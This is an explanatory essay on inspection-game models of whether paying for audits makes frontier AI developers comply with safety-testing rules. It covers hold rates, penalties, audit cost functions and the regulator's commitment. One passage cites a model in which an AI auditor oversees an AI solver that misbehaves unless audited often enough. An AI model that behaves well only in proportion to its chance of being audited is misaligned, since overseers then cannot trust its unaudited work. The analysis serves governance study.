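# Paying for a higher chance of audit: does it change how frontier AI developers comply?

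## The regulator, the developer and the basic inspection game

A regulator that sets rules for AI companies has the same difficulty as a tax office or an arms-control agency. The regulated party knows whether it obeyed, but the regulator has to rely on that party's reports and its own checks, which cost money. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a family of models for this situation called inspection games. They can be used to study whether a company obeys more often when the regulator pays for a higher chance of an audit.

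The companies in question develop frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best existing systems.

### What a regulator can know about a training run

A developer produces a model through a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant, as Kaplan explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

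A rule might cap the run's compute (the amount of calculation) or restrict its data. It might also require safety tests at set points, for example on whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, or safeguards such as security around the files that hold the model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch a log in which a company could record part of this: an entry for every job on its chips, with the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the kind of work, the user, the model and the data. A regulator with a true copy could check a compute rule more or less directly, but the company is the one that keeps the log.

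Outsiders see little of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes to publish figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and where the compute goes. The public sees such figures when a company decides to release them. Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist had published OpenAI's, and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. The article also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

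Safety tests are harder still to judge from outside. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers do let outside assessors in, usually under individually negotiated contracts, and can then influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its findings. Regulators in other industries face similar problems. Bier and Lin (2013) observed that regulated firms in technically sophisticated industries often do their own risk analysis, and may know more than the regulator about how safe their facilities are.

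### A game without audits

A simple case with one rule and two choices for each side shows how this dependence affects behaviour. Suppose the rule requires a developer to run a fixed set of safety tests while training a model. The developer can comply, or it can violate the rule by skipping tests and reporting that it ran them. The regulator receives a report that looks the same in both cases. It can accept the report and let the release go ahead, or it can hold the model, which means stopping the release for a full review without any audit evidence of a violation.

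The payoffs below are illustrative values for the four possible outcomes, with the regulator's payoff first and the developer's second. Nobody has measured them, and a real regulator would find each one hard to settle.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator accepts | 0, 0 | −20, 4 |
| Regulator holds | −5, −2 | 0, −12 |

The baseline payoff is zero for both players, when the regulator accepts a compliant developer's report. If the regulator accepts a false report, it loses 20 because the public bears the risk of an untested model, and the developer gains 4 from the time and money it saved. A hold on a compliant developer wastes review effort and delays a sound product, so the regulator loses 5 and the developer loses 2. If a hold catches a violation, the regulator avoids the harm and gets zero, and the developer loses 12 in penalties, repeated work and lost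 sales.

This is an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to check and the other whether to break a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the uses of such models. The early work dates from the 1960s and aimed to help monitor arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013, *Inspection and crime prevention*). Applications to AI are recent. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect an AI operator that must remove people's data from a trained model, and the operator chooses how thoroughly to remove it. That game closely resembles the example here, but it concerns data deletion rather than the conduct of a training run.

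No pair of fixed choices in the table is stable. If the regulator accepts and the developer complies, the developer can do better by violating, which gets it 4 instead of 0. If the developer violates, the regulator does better to hold, which gets it 0 instead of −20. If the regulator holds, the developer does better to comply, which loses it 2 instead of 12. Once the developer complies, the regulator does better to accept, which returns both to the first pair of choices.

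A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. None of the four cells qualifies, so the equilibrium must involve mixed strategies, meaning that each side chooses between its two actions at random, with set probabilities. A side will randomise only if both actions give it the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would take the better one. Each side's probabilities must therefore make the other side indifferent between its two actions, and that condition is enough to solve the game.

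Write q for the violation rate, the probability that the developer breaks the rule. Accepting gives the regulator −20 whenever the developer violates, or −20q on average. Holding costs it 5 whenever the developer complies, or −5(1 − q) on average. The two are equal when

20q = 5(1 − q), so q = 5/25 = 20%.

Now write h for the probability that the regulator holds. Complying gives the developer −2h. Violating gives it 4 when the regulator accepts and −12 when the regulator holds, or 4(1 − h) − 12h = 4 − 16h. The two are equal when

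−2h = 4 − 16h, so h = 4/14, about 28.6%.

The 20% can be the share of training runs, across many runs or many developers, in which a developer cuts corners on safety tests, or it can be the regulator's well-founded uncertainty about a single run. Neither interpretation requires a developer to choose at random. The outcome is poor in both cases, and the regulator loses 4 on average. Because the developer and the regulator choose independently, four in five holds fall on a developer that complied, and five in seven violations go through to release.

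### Why a larger penalty leaves the violation rate alone

Suppose the legislature doubles the developer's loss from a caught violation, from 12 to 24. The violation rate in this game stays at exactly 20%, though most people would expect it to fall.

The equation that fixes q contains only the regulator's payoffs, and the developer's penalty appears only in the equation for h. If the regulator kept holding at the old rate of 28.6%, violating would not be worth the risk under the doubled penalty, and every developer would comply. But a regulator that expected universal compliance would have no reason to hold anything, so it would hold less often, until violating was worth the risk again. The larger penalty therefore leads to fewer holds but no more compliance.

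| Change to the example | Violation rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28.6% |
| Caught violation costs the developer 24, not 12 | 20% | 15.4% |
| Undetected violation earns the developer 8, not 4 | 20% | 44.4% |
| Needless hold costs the regulator 2.5, not 5 | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| Accepted violation costs the regulator 40, not 20 | 11.1% | 28.6% |

In the second row, there are fewer holds but the same number of violations, so the share of all models that are released after a violation rises from 14.3% to 16.9%.

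The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known. A driver deciding whether to speed should not treat the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, because police respond to how drivers behave. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) called treating the two alike the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" and included regulation among the fields where people commit it. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) argued that a government that wants to reduce crime has to change the payoffs of the police. The last two rows of the table illustrate this advice with numbers.

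This went against the standard economics of crime. Gary Becker had suggested in 1968 that the best enforcement combines the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of being caught, as Franckx (2002) recalls in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*. If Tsebelis is right, when a legislature raises penalties, the chance of being caught falls as a result and the amount of crime stays the same.

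The result holds only under several conditions. One is that the regulator does not care about the penalty for its own sake. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more worthwhile and lowers the violation rate. In the AI example, the violation rate also falls, from 20% to 16.7%, if the regulator counts each violation it catches as a gain of 5, perhaps because its budget or reputation depends on catches.

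*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed that even with simultaneous moves, the result holds only for sufficiently small changes in payoffs, and only when the players choose among separate options rather than along a continuous scale. In the AI example, if the developer lost only 1 from a caught violation, less than the 2 it loses when the regulator holds a compliant model, it would violate every time. Raising that loss from 1 to 12 cuts violations from 100% to 20%, but raising it from 12 to 24 doesn't reduce them further. The penalty has to be large enough to make a caught violation worse for the developer than a needless delay. The restriction to separate options fits AI poorly, since a developer can run most of its safety tests and skimp on the rest.

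Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses an inspection game to model one AI system overseeing another, summarises experiments in which people played these games. Higher penalties reduced inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than it predicts.

One possible reason is that people copy what works instead of calculating an equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who imitate more successful peers, and found that high penalties did suppress crime. Penalties only slightly above the gain from the crime also suppressed it, and crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. When inspectors were very scarce relative to citizens,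 the size of the penalty again made no difference. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to frontier AI, where a few well-advised companies study their regulator closely, so the equilibrium calculation seems the better starting point.

### What changes if the regulator moves first

The main objection to Tsebelis concerns the order of play. The calculation above treats the two choices as simultaneous, meaning that the regulator does not see the developer's choice when it makes its own, and the developer cannot count on any particular hold rate announced in advance. This holds even though the developer finishes or skips its tests well before the regulator decides on a hold. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argued that in law enforcement the authority often announces a policy and sticks to it, and offenders respond to that policy. Under this order of play, the penalty affects whether offenders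 comply.

A tax example in Rasmusen's lecture notes *Mixing* (2006) shows how much it matters whether an inspector can commit to an audit rate beforehand. Preventing or catching a cheat is worth 4 to the tax office, obeying the law costs a taxpayer 1, and a cheat who is audited pays a fine. If an audit costs 2, the fine is 5 and both sides move simultaneously, the tax office audits one taxpayer in five and half of all taxpayers cheat. If the office can instead commit in advance to auditing a random one in five, nobody cheats, even though the audit rate is the same. Von Stengel finds the same pattern in games with many periods. When the inspector commits to the schedule it would have used anyway, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain.

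In the AI example, a regulator that could bind itself to hold 28.6% of models, or slightly more, would get full compliance, and its average loss would fall from 4 to about 1.4. Doubling the developer's loss from a caught violation would now help, because it would lower the necessary hold rate to 15.4%. But every hold would fall on a developer that had complied, and the regulator, knowing this, would save 5 each time it quietly let a model through. Developers who expected it to do so would go back to violating, and the simultaneous game would return. Even when the regulator moves first, some incentives have counterintuitive effects. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) reports the one described in its title.

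The objection therefore defeats any general claim that penalties do not matter, but Tsebelis's result still holds for a regulator that cannot commit to a policy in advance. For that regulator, the violation rate depends only on the regulator's own payoffs, including what it loses by holding models without knowing whether they comply. With an audit, it would know which models to hold. Does paying for a higher audit probability, the chance that an audit the regulator pays for takes place, change how often the developer breaks the rule? Does the answer still hold if the developer can alter the records that the auditor reads?

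## How buying audit probability changes each side's choices

The regulator may be able to audit only some training runs, and an audit it has paid for may not happen. Its budget therefore buys only a probability of an audit, and the developer has to decide whether that probability is high enough to worry about.

Young and Belmonte (2020) worked out a general theory of such purchases in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*. In their Oracle Games, one player can pay a third party, the oracle, for a chance to learn the other player's choice. Their example is a firm that hires spies to steal a competitor's files. The firm pays whether or not the spies succeed, but any files they bring back are probably genuine. No published study seems to have applied the model to AI training runs, so the regulator and developer below are only an illustration, with the same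 invented payoffs as in the basic game.

### How the purchase works

An Oracle Game has four stages:

1. The buyer decides how much to pay the oracle. Call this amount x. It can be zero.
2. The other player makes its choice.
3. With probability I(x), the oracle reveals that choice to the buyer. Otherwise it stays silent.
4. The buyer makes its own choice. Both players get their payoffs, and the buyer's payoff falls by x.

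The other player never sees x, so it can't react to the spending directly and can only work out what a sensible buyer would spend. In the AI example, I(x) is the audit cost function, which relates what the regulator spends to the audit probability it gets.

Any answer the oracle gives is correct, and the chance that it gives none is the same whatever the other player did. A regulator whose audit yields no answer should therefore think a violation exactly as likely as before. In an earlier model, from Solan and Yariv's *Games with Espionage*, the buyer instead gets a noisy signal, which can be wrong.

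To solve the game, Young and Belmonte combine two payoff tables. M is the table of the original game. R contains the payoffs when the buyer knows the other player's choice and makes the best reply to it. If the probability of an answer is I, the players face the blended table

M(1 − I) + R·I,

and the buyer also pays x. For any fixed level of spending this is an ordinary game with an ordinary equilibrium.

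How much the buyer should spend depends on the value of information, V, which is how much better the buyer does when it knows the other player's choice than when it does not. If the other player always does the same thing, V is zero, because the oracle could only confirm what the buyer already expected. An equilibrium in which both players make fixed choices is therefore unchanged when an oracle becomes available.

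Write I′(x) for the extra probability that one more unit of money buys. That unit is worth V·I′(x) to the buyer, who keeps spending as long as this exceeds 1 and stops when

V·I′(x) = 1.

Young and Belmonte's first theorem applies when the cost function is smooth and the buyer spends something, but not enough to guarantee an audit. The players are then in equilibrium exactly when their strategies solve the blended game and the spending satisfies V·I′(x) = 1. If V·I′(x) is already below 1 for the first unit of money, the buyer spends nothing.

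They also show that it is safe to assume that extra money never buys probability at an increasing rate. A buyer would never pay more for a smaller chance of an answer, and if the oracle offers only a few large packages, the buyer can choose between them at random to get any average in between. For example, a regulator that can buy only complete audits can audit a random quarter of training runs.

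### Why more information may leave the other player's behaviour unchanged

In the model, the other player often doesn't change how careful it is when the buyer purchases more information. As in the basic game, the other player's probabilities have to keep the buyer indifferent between its options. But the buyer has a real decision to make only when the oracle is silent, since otherwise the best reply is obvious. When the oracle is silent, the buyer's payoffs are the same as in the original game, so the same probabilities keep it indifferent, no matter how often the oracle is silent.

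This remains true until there is enough information to make one of the other player's options dominated, meaning that some alternative is at least as good whatever the buyer does. Young and Belmonte call this point a node. The other player's strategy is constant between nodes.

The simplest example is a game in which two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose option 1, the second player pays the first 1. If both choose option 2, the second player pays 2. If their choices differ, neither pays. Without an oracle, each player chooses option 1 two-thirds of the time, and the first player wins 2/3 on average. It would win 4/3 on average if it knew the other's choice, so V, the difference, is 2/3. The first player therefore buys information until I′(x) has fallen to 3/2.

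If the cost function is I(x) = √x, the first player pays 1/9 for a one-in-three chance of an answer, and the second player still chooses option 2 one time in three, as before. If information becomes cheaper, with I(x) = 2√x, the first player pays only 1/16 and gets an answer half the time. The second player then loses at least 1 on average by choosing option 2, which is the most it could lose on option 1. It still chooses option 2, but only one time in eight.

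This pattern can repeat with three options. In Young and Belmonte's example, as information gets cheaper, the chance of an answer rises to 20% and stays there while the other player gradually gives up its riskiest option. It then rises to 50% and stays there while the other player moves away from the next riskiest. A developer with several ways of breaking a rule might respond similarly to cheaper audits, first dropping the violations that would hurt it most if an audit found them and continuing with the others for a while.

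### The AI example with audits

In the AI example the developer has only two options, to comply or to violate. An audit always reveals which it chose. If the developer complied, the regulator accepts the model and both get 0. If it violated, the regulator stops the release, so the regulator gets 0 and the developer gets −12. When no audit takes place, the regulator has to choose between accepting and holding as before. The blended table, before the regulator's spending, is:

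| When no audit takes place | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator accepts | 0, 0 | −20(1 − I), 4 − 16I |
| Regulator holds | −5(1 − I), −2(1 − I) | 0, −12 |

The entry 4 − 16I is the developer's average payoff from violating when the regulator accepts every unaudited model. It gains 4 with probability 1 − I and loses 12 with probability I. Complying would give it 0, so violating stops paying when

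I = 4/(4 + 12) = 25%.

This is the deterrence threshold, the audit probability at which breaking the rule stops being better for the developer than complying. In general, it equals the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a detected one. It is also a node, because above 25% the developer does worse by violating than by complying, whether or not the regulator holds unaudited models.

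The result also depends on the audit cost function. Nobody has measured one for frontier AI, so suppose that

I(x) = √(x/c),

a form that Young and Belmonte also use for their illustrations. Here c is the price of a certain audit, and a smaller c means cheaper audits. Returns diminish, since doubling the audit probability takes four times the money.

At the 20% violation rate of the basic game, a regulator with no audit result loses 4 on average whether it accepts or holds. With an audit it loses nothing, so V is 4. The slope of the cost function is I′(x) = 1/(2cI), and the condition V·I′(x) = 1 becomes

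4/(2cI) = 1, so I = 2/c.

When c is 20, the regulator buys an audit probability of 10%, and when c is 10 it buys 20%. When c falls to 8, the audit probability reaches the deterrence threshold, and it stays there as c falls further. The table gives the equilibrium for several values of c. The hold rate is the share of unaudited models that the regulator holds.

| Price of a certain audit (c) | Audit probability | Spending | Hold rate | Violation rate | Models released after a violation | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
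|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits available | 0% | 0 | 28.6% | 20% | 14.3% | −0.57 | −4 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.2 | 19.0% | 20% | 14.6% | −0.34 | −3.8 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.4 | 7.1% | 20% | 14.9% | −0.11 | −3.6 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 15.0% | 0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 0% | 10% | 7.5% | 0 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.125 | 0% | 5% | 3.75% | 0 | −0.88 |

These are the only equilibria. Young and Belmonte prove that the equilibrium is unique if the blended game has a single solution everywhere except at nodes, returns strictly diminish, and V never rises as the buyer gets more information. All three conditions hold here, because V equals 4 below the threshold and 0 above it, where the developer always complies.

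### Expensive audits only replace holds

As c falls from 20 to 8, the regulator spends 2.5 times as much and audits 2.5 times as often, but the developer still violates in 20% of runs.

Suppose c is 10 and the developer responds to the 20% audit probability by cutting its violation rate to 15%. Without an audit result, the regulator would lose 3 on average by accepting the model and 4.25 by holding it, so it would accept every unaudited model. Because the audit would then be the developer's only risk, violating would be worth 4 − 16 × 20% = 0.8 on average. Complying would be worth 0, so the developer would return to violating.

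The hold rate changes instead. As the regulator audits more, it holds fewer of the models it didn't audit. It holds 19% of them when c is 20, 7% when c is 10 and none when c is 8. The developer faces a higher risk of an audit but a lower risk of a hold, so on balance it is no more deterred than before.

The developer is better off with audits because the regulator needlessly holds fewer compliant models. These holds fall from 22.9% of all models with no audits to 13.7% when c is 20, 4.6% when c is 10 and zero when c is 8, and the developer's average payoff rises from −0.57 to 0. On these numbers, an AI company should welcome a modest audit programme, so its support would not be evidence that the programme will change its behaviour.

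The public gets slightly less protection with audits, because the share of all models released after a violation rises from 14.3% with no audits to 15% when c is 8. A needless hold lowers a compliant developer's payoff by 2, which makes complying less attractive, so a regulator that relies on holds has to stop 28.6% of violations to compensate. An audit doesn't lower that payoff in this example, so stopping 25% of violations is enough. The regulator still gains overall, because the losses it avoids from needless holds exceed its spending on audits and its losses from the extra violations.

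As in the basic game, the developer can't rely on any audit rate announced beforehand. The game would be different if a legislature forced the regulator to audit more than 25% of runs and could make the developer believe it.

### Cheap audits reduce violations

Once c drops below 8, the regulator can't simply keep buying more audit probability. Suppose c is 4 and the developer still violates in 20% of runs. The regulator would want an audit probability of 50%. But at 50%, the developer would lose an average of 4 by violating, so it would stop, and audits would find no violations. The regulator would then cancel the audits, and the developer would start violating again.

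The only stable audit probability is 25%, at which the developer is indifferent between complying and violating. For the regulator to be content with exactly 25%, violations have to be rare enough that further audits aren't worth their price. At that audit probability, the condition V·I′(x) = 1 requires V to equal c/2. A regulator that accepts all unaudited models loses 20q on average, where q is the violation rate, and an audit would save it that loss. So

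20q = c/2, and q = c/40.

Violations fall to 10% when c is 4 and to 5% when c is 2. The audit probability stays at 25%, as it was when c was 8, but each reduction in c makes it cheaper, so spending falls to 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. The developer violates less because the regulator would respond to a higher violation rate with more audits, and cheaper audits make that response worthwhile at a lower violation rate.

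So spending, audit probability and compliance need not move together. The regulator spends 0.25 both when c is 16 and when c is 4, but it audits 12.5% of runs in the first case, with a violation rate of 20%, and 25% in the second, with a violation rate of 10%. An official could not tell from an audit programme's budget whether it had improved compliance. The number of audits would also be a poor guide, since the audit probability is 25% both when the violation rate is 20% and when it is 5%.

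The results for cheap audits match simpler models in which inspection is the inspector's only tool. Rauhut and Junker (2009) set out the standard version in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. In equilibrium, the crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal, and the inspection rate is the gain from the crime divided by the punishment. Making inspections cheaper therefore reduces crime but leaves the inspection rate unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes an equilibrium of the same form between two AI systems, a solver and an auditor. A lower audit cost makes the solver behave well more often but doesn't change the audit probability, which depends only on the solver's rewards and penalties.

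The shape of the cost function also matters. Suppose every audit costs a flat fee, so auditing twice as many runs costs twice as much. At any fee above 4, the regulator buys no audits, because V is only 4, and the violation rate stays at 20%. At any fee below 4, it audits 25% of runs, and the violation rate is the fee divided by 20, or 10% at a fee of 2. The audit rate therefore jumps from zero to 25% instead of rising gradually. Young and Belmonte noted that with fixed-price information, the equilibria lie only at nodes unless the price equals V exactly. Even with a flat fee, making audits cheaper doesn't improve compliance until the fee falls below 4.

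### When the regulator cannot hold without evidence

These results depend heavily on the regulator's power to hold an unaudited model. If the law let the regulator stop a release only after an audit had found a violation, every unaudited model would be released, and the developer would violate every time unless the audit probability reached 25%.

If the developer always violates, each audit saves the regulator 20, so V is 20 and the regulator buys an audit probability of 10/c. That probability is only 12.5% when c is 80 and reaches 25% when c falls to 40. Below 40, the violation rate is c/40, by the same reasoning as before.

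| Price of a certain audit (c) | Audit probability, with holds | Violation rate, with holds | Audit probability, without holds | Violation rate, without holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.5% | 20% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |

A regulator that can't hold models has only audits to deter violations. When c is 20, it spends 1.25 on audits, more than six times as much as a regulator that can hold models, and still gets two and a half times as many violations. When c is 8 or less, the power to hold models makes no difference, because the regulator would never use it.

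Cheaper audits also reduce violations much more when the regulator lacks the power to hold. If the audit price c falls from 40 to 10, violations drop from 100% to 25% without that power. With it, violations stay at 20%, because holds were already keeping them that low. Whether paying for audits improves compliance therefore depends a good deal on what the regulator would have done without them.

A regulator can also reduce violations by improving the hold itself. If it halves its loss from a needless hold, perhaps through a faster review, violations fall to 11.1%, as in the basic game. At a c of 8, the regulator would also buy fewer audits, 13.9% instead of 25%, because holding would be a better alternative to auditing.

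The data-deletion game in *Governing AI Forgetting* has no counterpart to a hold. The operator can't see how many tests the auditor runs, so the auditor, like the buyer in an Oracle Game, can't use this number to influence the operator. It weighs only the fines it expects to collect against the cost of the tests. But deletion is a matter of degree, so the operator responds smoothly. The equilibrium equation implies that any reduction in the cost per test leads to more thorough deletion.

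Even there, the amount of inspection can be a poor guide to compliance. When fines are high and many people ask for deletion, a further rise in requests makes the operator delete less thoroughly. Its failures become easier to detect, so the auditor catches more violations with fewer tests. A regulator that took the drop in testing as a sign of better compliance would be wrong.

### When a larger penalty matters

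In the basic game, a larger penalty for a detected violation did not change the violation rate, but it can when the regulator is able to buy audit probability. If the legislature raises the developer's loss from a detected violation from 12 to 36, the deterrence threshold falls to 4/(4 + 36) = 10%. The regulator reaches this threshold when c is at or below 20, and the violation rate is then c/100.

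| Price of a certain audit (c) | Audit probability, penalty 12 | Violation rate, penalty 12 | Audit probability, penalty 36 | Violation rate, penalty 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 25% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2% |

As long as audits are expensive, the larger penalty only reduces holds, as in the basic game. When c is 10, the larger penalty halves both the audit probability and the violation rate, and cuts the regulator's spending from 0.4 to 0.1.

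A larger penalty reduces violations here by changing the regulator's costs. Under diminishing returns, the first few percentage points of audit probability are the cheapest. If a large penalty means the regulator needs to audit only 10% of runs, it could audit slightly more for very little money, and it would do so unless violations were rare. With a flat fee per audit, the violation rate is the fee divided by 20 whatever the penalty, and a larger penalty only reduces the number of audits. So the old result that penalties don't affect compliance holds if every audit costs the same. Larger penalties should improve compliance if suitable auditors are scarce, so that each additional audit costs more than the last.

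*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also uses a deterrence threshold: a company holding personal data complies only if compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses. For the AI developer, the equivalent comparison is between 4 and 16I.

An audit does not always detect a fault. In an example from the same text, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 data controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, which gives a 32% chance of finding any particular fault. If the auditor spotted only half of the faults in the controls it checked, the chance would be 20%. A company with a 25% threshold would comply in the first case and leave the fault in place in the second, even though the auditor checks the same number of controls. In the AI example, every audit reveals the truth, so the probability of detection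 equals the probability of audit.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same logic to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In its illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer, and 1.0 from one that its rival detects in time. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is detected in time, so the threshold probability of timely detection is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. At that threshold, a secret advance would no longer be worth trying, even though it would still succeed 68% of the time.

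In Gan's model, the two countries agree on the amount of monitoring and pay for it before either decides whether to cheat. Both can then comply fully at the threshold, and the cost of monitoring determines whether they are willing to sign. In Gan's example, halving that cost extends the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The AI regulator, by contrast, chooses its spending without the developer seeing it, and still faces violations in up to a fifth of runs at its threshold.

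### How people behave in experiments

Experiments with simpler inspection games give some idea of how far to trust these predictions. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play one for 30 rounds. Half of them could steal money from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

The theory predicted that the higher punishment would reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. In the experiment both fell, though inspections fell by less than predicted. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines reduced violations in an inspection experiment, although the theory predicted this for their version of the game.

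A later experiment bears more directly on cheap audits. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors stronger incentives to inspect. In theory, this should reduce crime without increasing inspections, just as a lower c reduces violations in the AI example while the audit probability stays at 25%. Crime among the 200 participants fell, but inspections also rose.

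If a real regulator behaved like these inspectors, cheaper audits would lead it to audit more than 25% of runs, and the developer would comply more than the table predicts. The regulator might also be slow to reduce its holds when it starts auditing. In that case, even expensive audits would improve compliance until the regulator noticed it was holding more models than necessary.

It is hard to say how long such an effect would last. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that when very large numbers of people copy whoever is doing better, rates of crime and inspection cycle around the equilibrium without settling on it. Violations could therefore fall after the audit budget is increased only because they were already at that point in the cycle, and rise again a few years later with the budget unchanged.

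## Why it matters whether the regulator can bind itself to audit

So far the developer has had to guess how much the regulator spends on audits. Suppose instead that the regulator publishes an audit probability before the training run begins and can't go back on it. The developer then only has to compare the published figure with its deterrence threshold, which is 25% in the AI example.

### The same audits, but no violations

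If the regulator publishes an audit probability slightly above 25%, the developer complies. The regulator can then release every unaudited model, and its only loss is what it spends on audits. If spending x buys an audit probability of I(x) = √(x/c), a probability of I costs cI², so 25% costs c/16.

When c is 8, the regulator spends 0.5 and audits 25% of runs with or without a binding announcement. Without the announcement, the developer violates in 20% of runs and the regulator's total loss is 3.5. A binding announcement stops the violations and reduces the total loss to about 0.5.

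| Price of a certain audit (c) | Audit probability, no announcement | Violation rate, no announcement | Regulator's loss, no announcement | Regulator's loss, binding 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 25% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 1.75 | 0.25 |

When c is 8 or less, the binding policy needs no extra money and cuts the regulator's loss to a seventh. When audits are more expensive, it needs a larger budget. When c is 20, for example, it needs 1.25 instead of 0.2. The regulator can save some of this by also promising random holds. If c is 20 and the regulator audits just over one run in seven and holds one in seven of the rest, the developer still complies and the regulator loses about 1.02.

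A regulator with no power to hold models gains the most from an announcement. When c is 40, it loses 2.5 with an announcement and 17.5 without one, because the developer then violates every time.

The advantage of committing doesn't depend on the invented payoffs. Von Stengel proved it for inspection games with two choices on each side, provided the inspector prefers that the inspectee obey at the inspection probability of the simultaneous game. The inspectee is indifferent between obeying and violating at exactly that probability, but the inspector can make obeying the better choice by inspecting slightly more often.

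Committing to too low a chance of audit achieves very little. If the regulator commits to 22%, the developer still violates in 20% of runs when the regulator can hold models, and in all of them when it can't. This matters because nobody knows a developer's true gain from breaking a rule. If the gain is 5 instead of 4, the threshold is 5/17, or about 29%, and a binding 25% leaves violations at 20%. With c at 8, committing to 30% would cost 0.72, which is 0.22 more than committing to 25%. That extra cost is small compared with the loss of 3.5 it guards against, so a regulator that is unsure of the threshold should commit to a higher chance of audit.

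### A promise the regulator would rather break

Announcing audits has the same weakness as announcing holds. Once every developer complies, the regulator could save its whole audit budget by quietly cancelling the audits. A developer that expects this will ignore the announcement.

Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, trace this result to Reinganum and Wilde (1985), who found that full compliance is impossible in a one-off encounter unless the inspector can fully commit. They also give an example of oversight weakening as trust grows. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration let aircraft manufacturers certify more of their own work to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators largely blamed the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight".

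A promise to audit at random is especially hard to enforce because, as Ahmadzadeh (2026) points out in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, a court has trouble telling whether somebody has broken a promise that involves chance. Suppose a developer carries out eight regulated training runs in a year, and the regulator promises to audit each with a probability of 25%. Even if the regulator keeps its promise, there is a 10% chance that it audits none of them, so a year without audits would be weak evidence that it broke the promise.

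### Taking the decision away from the regulator

One remedy is to make the lottery public, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe a leader as an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it, and argue that the idea is a natural fit for inspection. Von Stengel notes that the inspectee could hardly lead, because it has a legal duty to obey and can't openly declare that it will break the rules.

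Michael Maschler introduced inspector leadership in 1966. In von Stengel's account, a "roulette wheel" or another device with a verifiable probability determines whether the inspector inspects in each period. For AI, a public draw could pick the training runs to audit. Everybody would see which runs were picked, so the regulator could no longer claim that a skipped audit was due to chance. The draw has to happen after the developer has chosen whether to comply, or at least stay secret until then. Otherwise the developer would break the rules in the runs that were not drawn.

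A public lottery still leaves open how many audits there are. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the inspectee can count them. Suppose there is one inspection for two periods. If a violation succeeds, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the inspectee loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. The model then gives a one-in-three chance of inspection in the first period.

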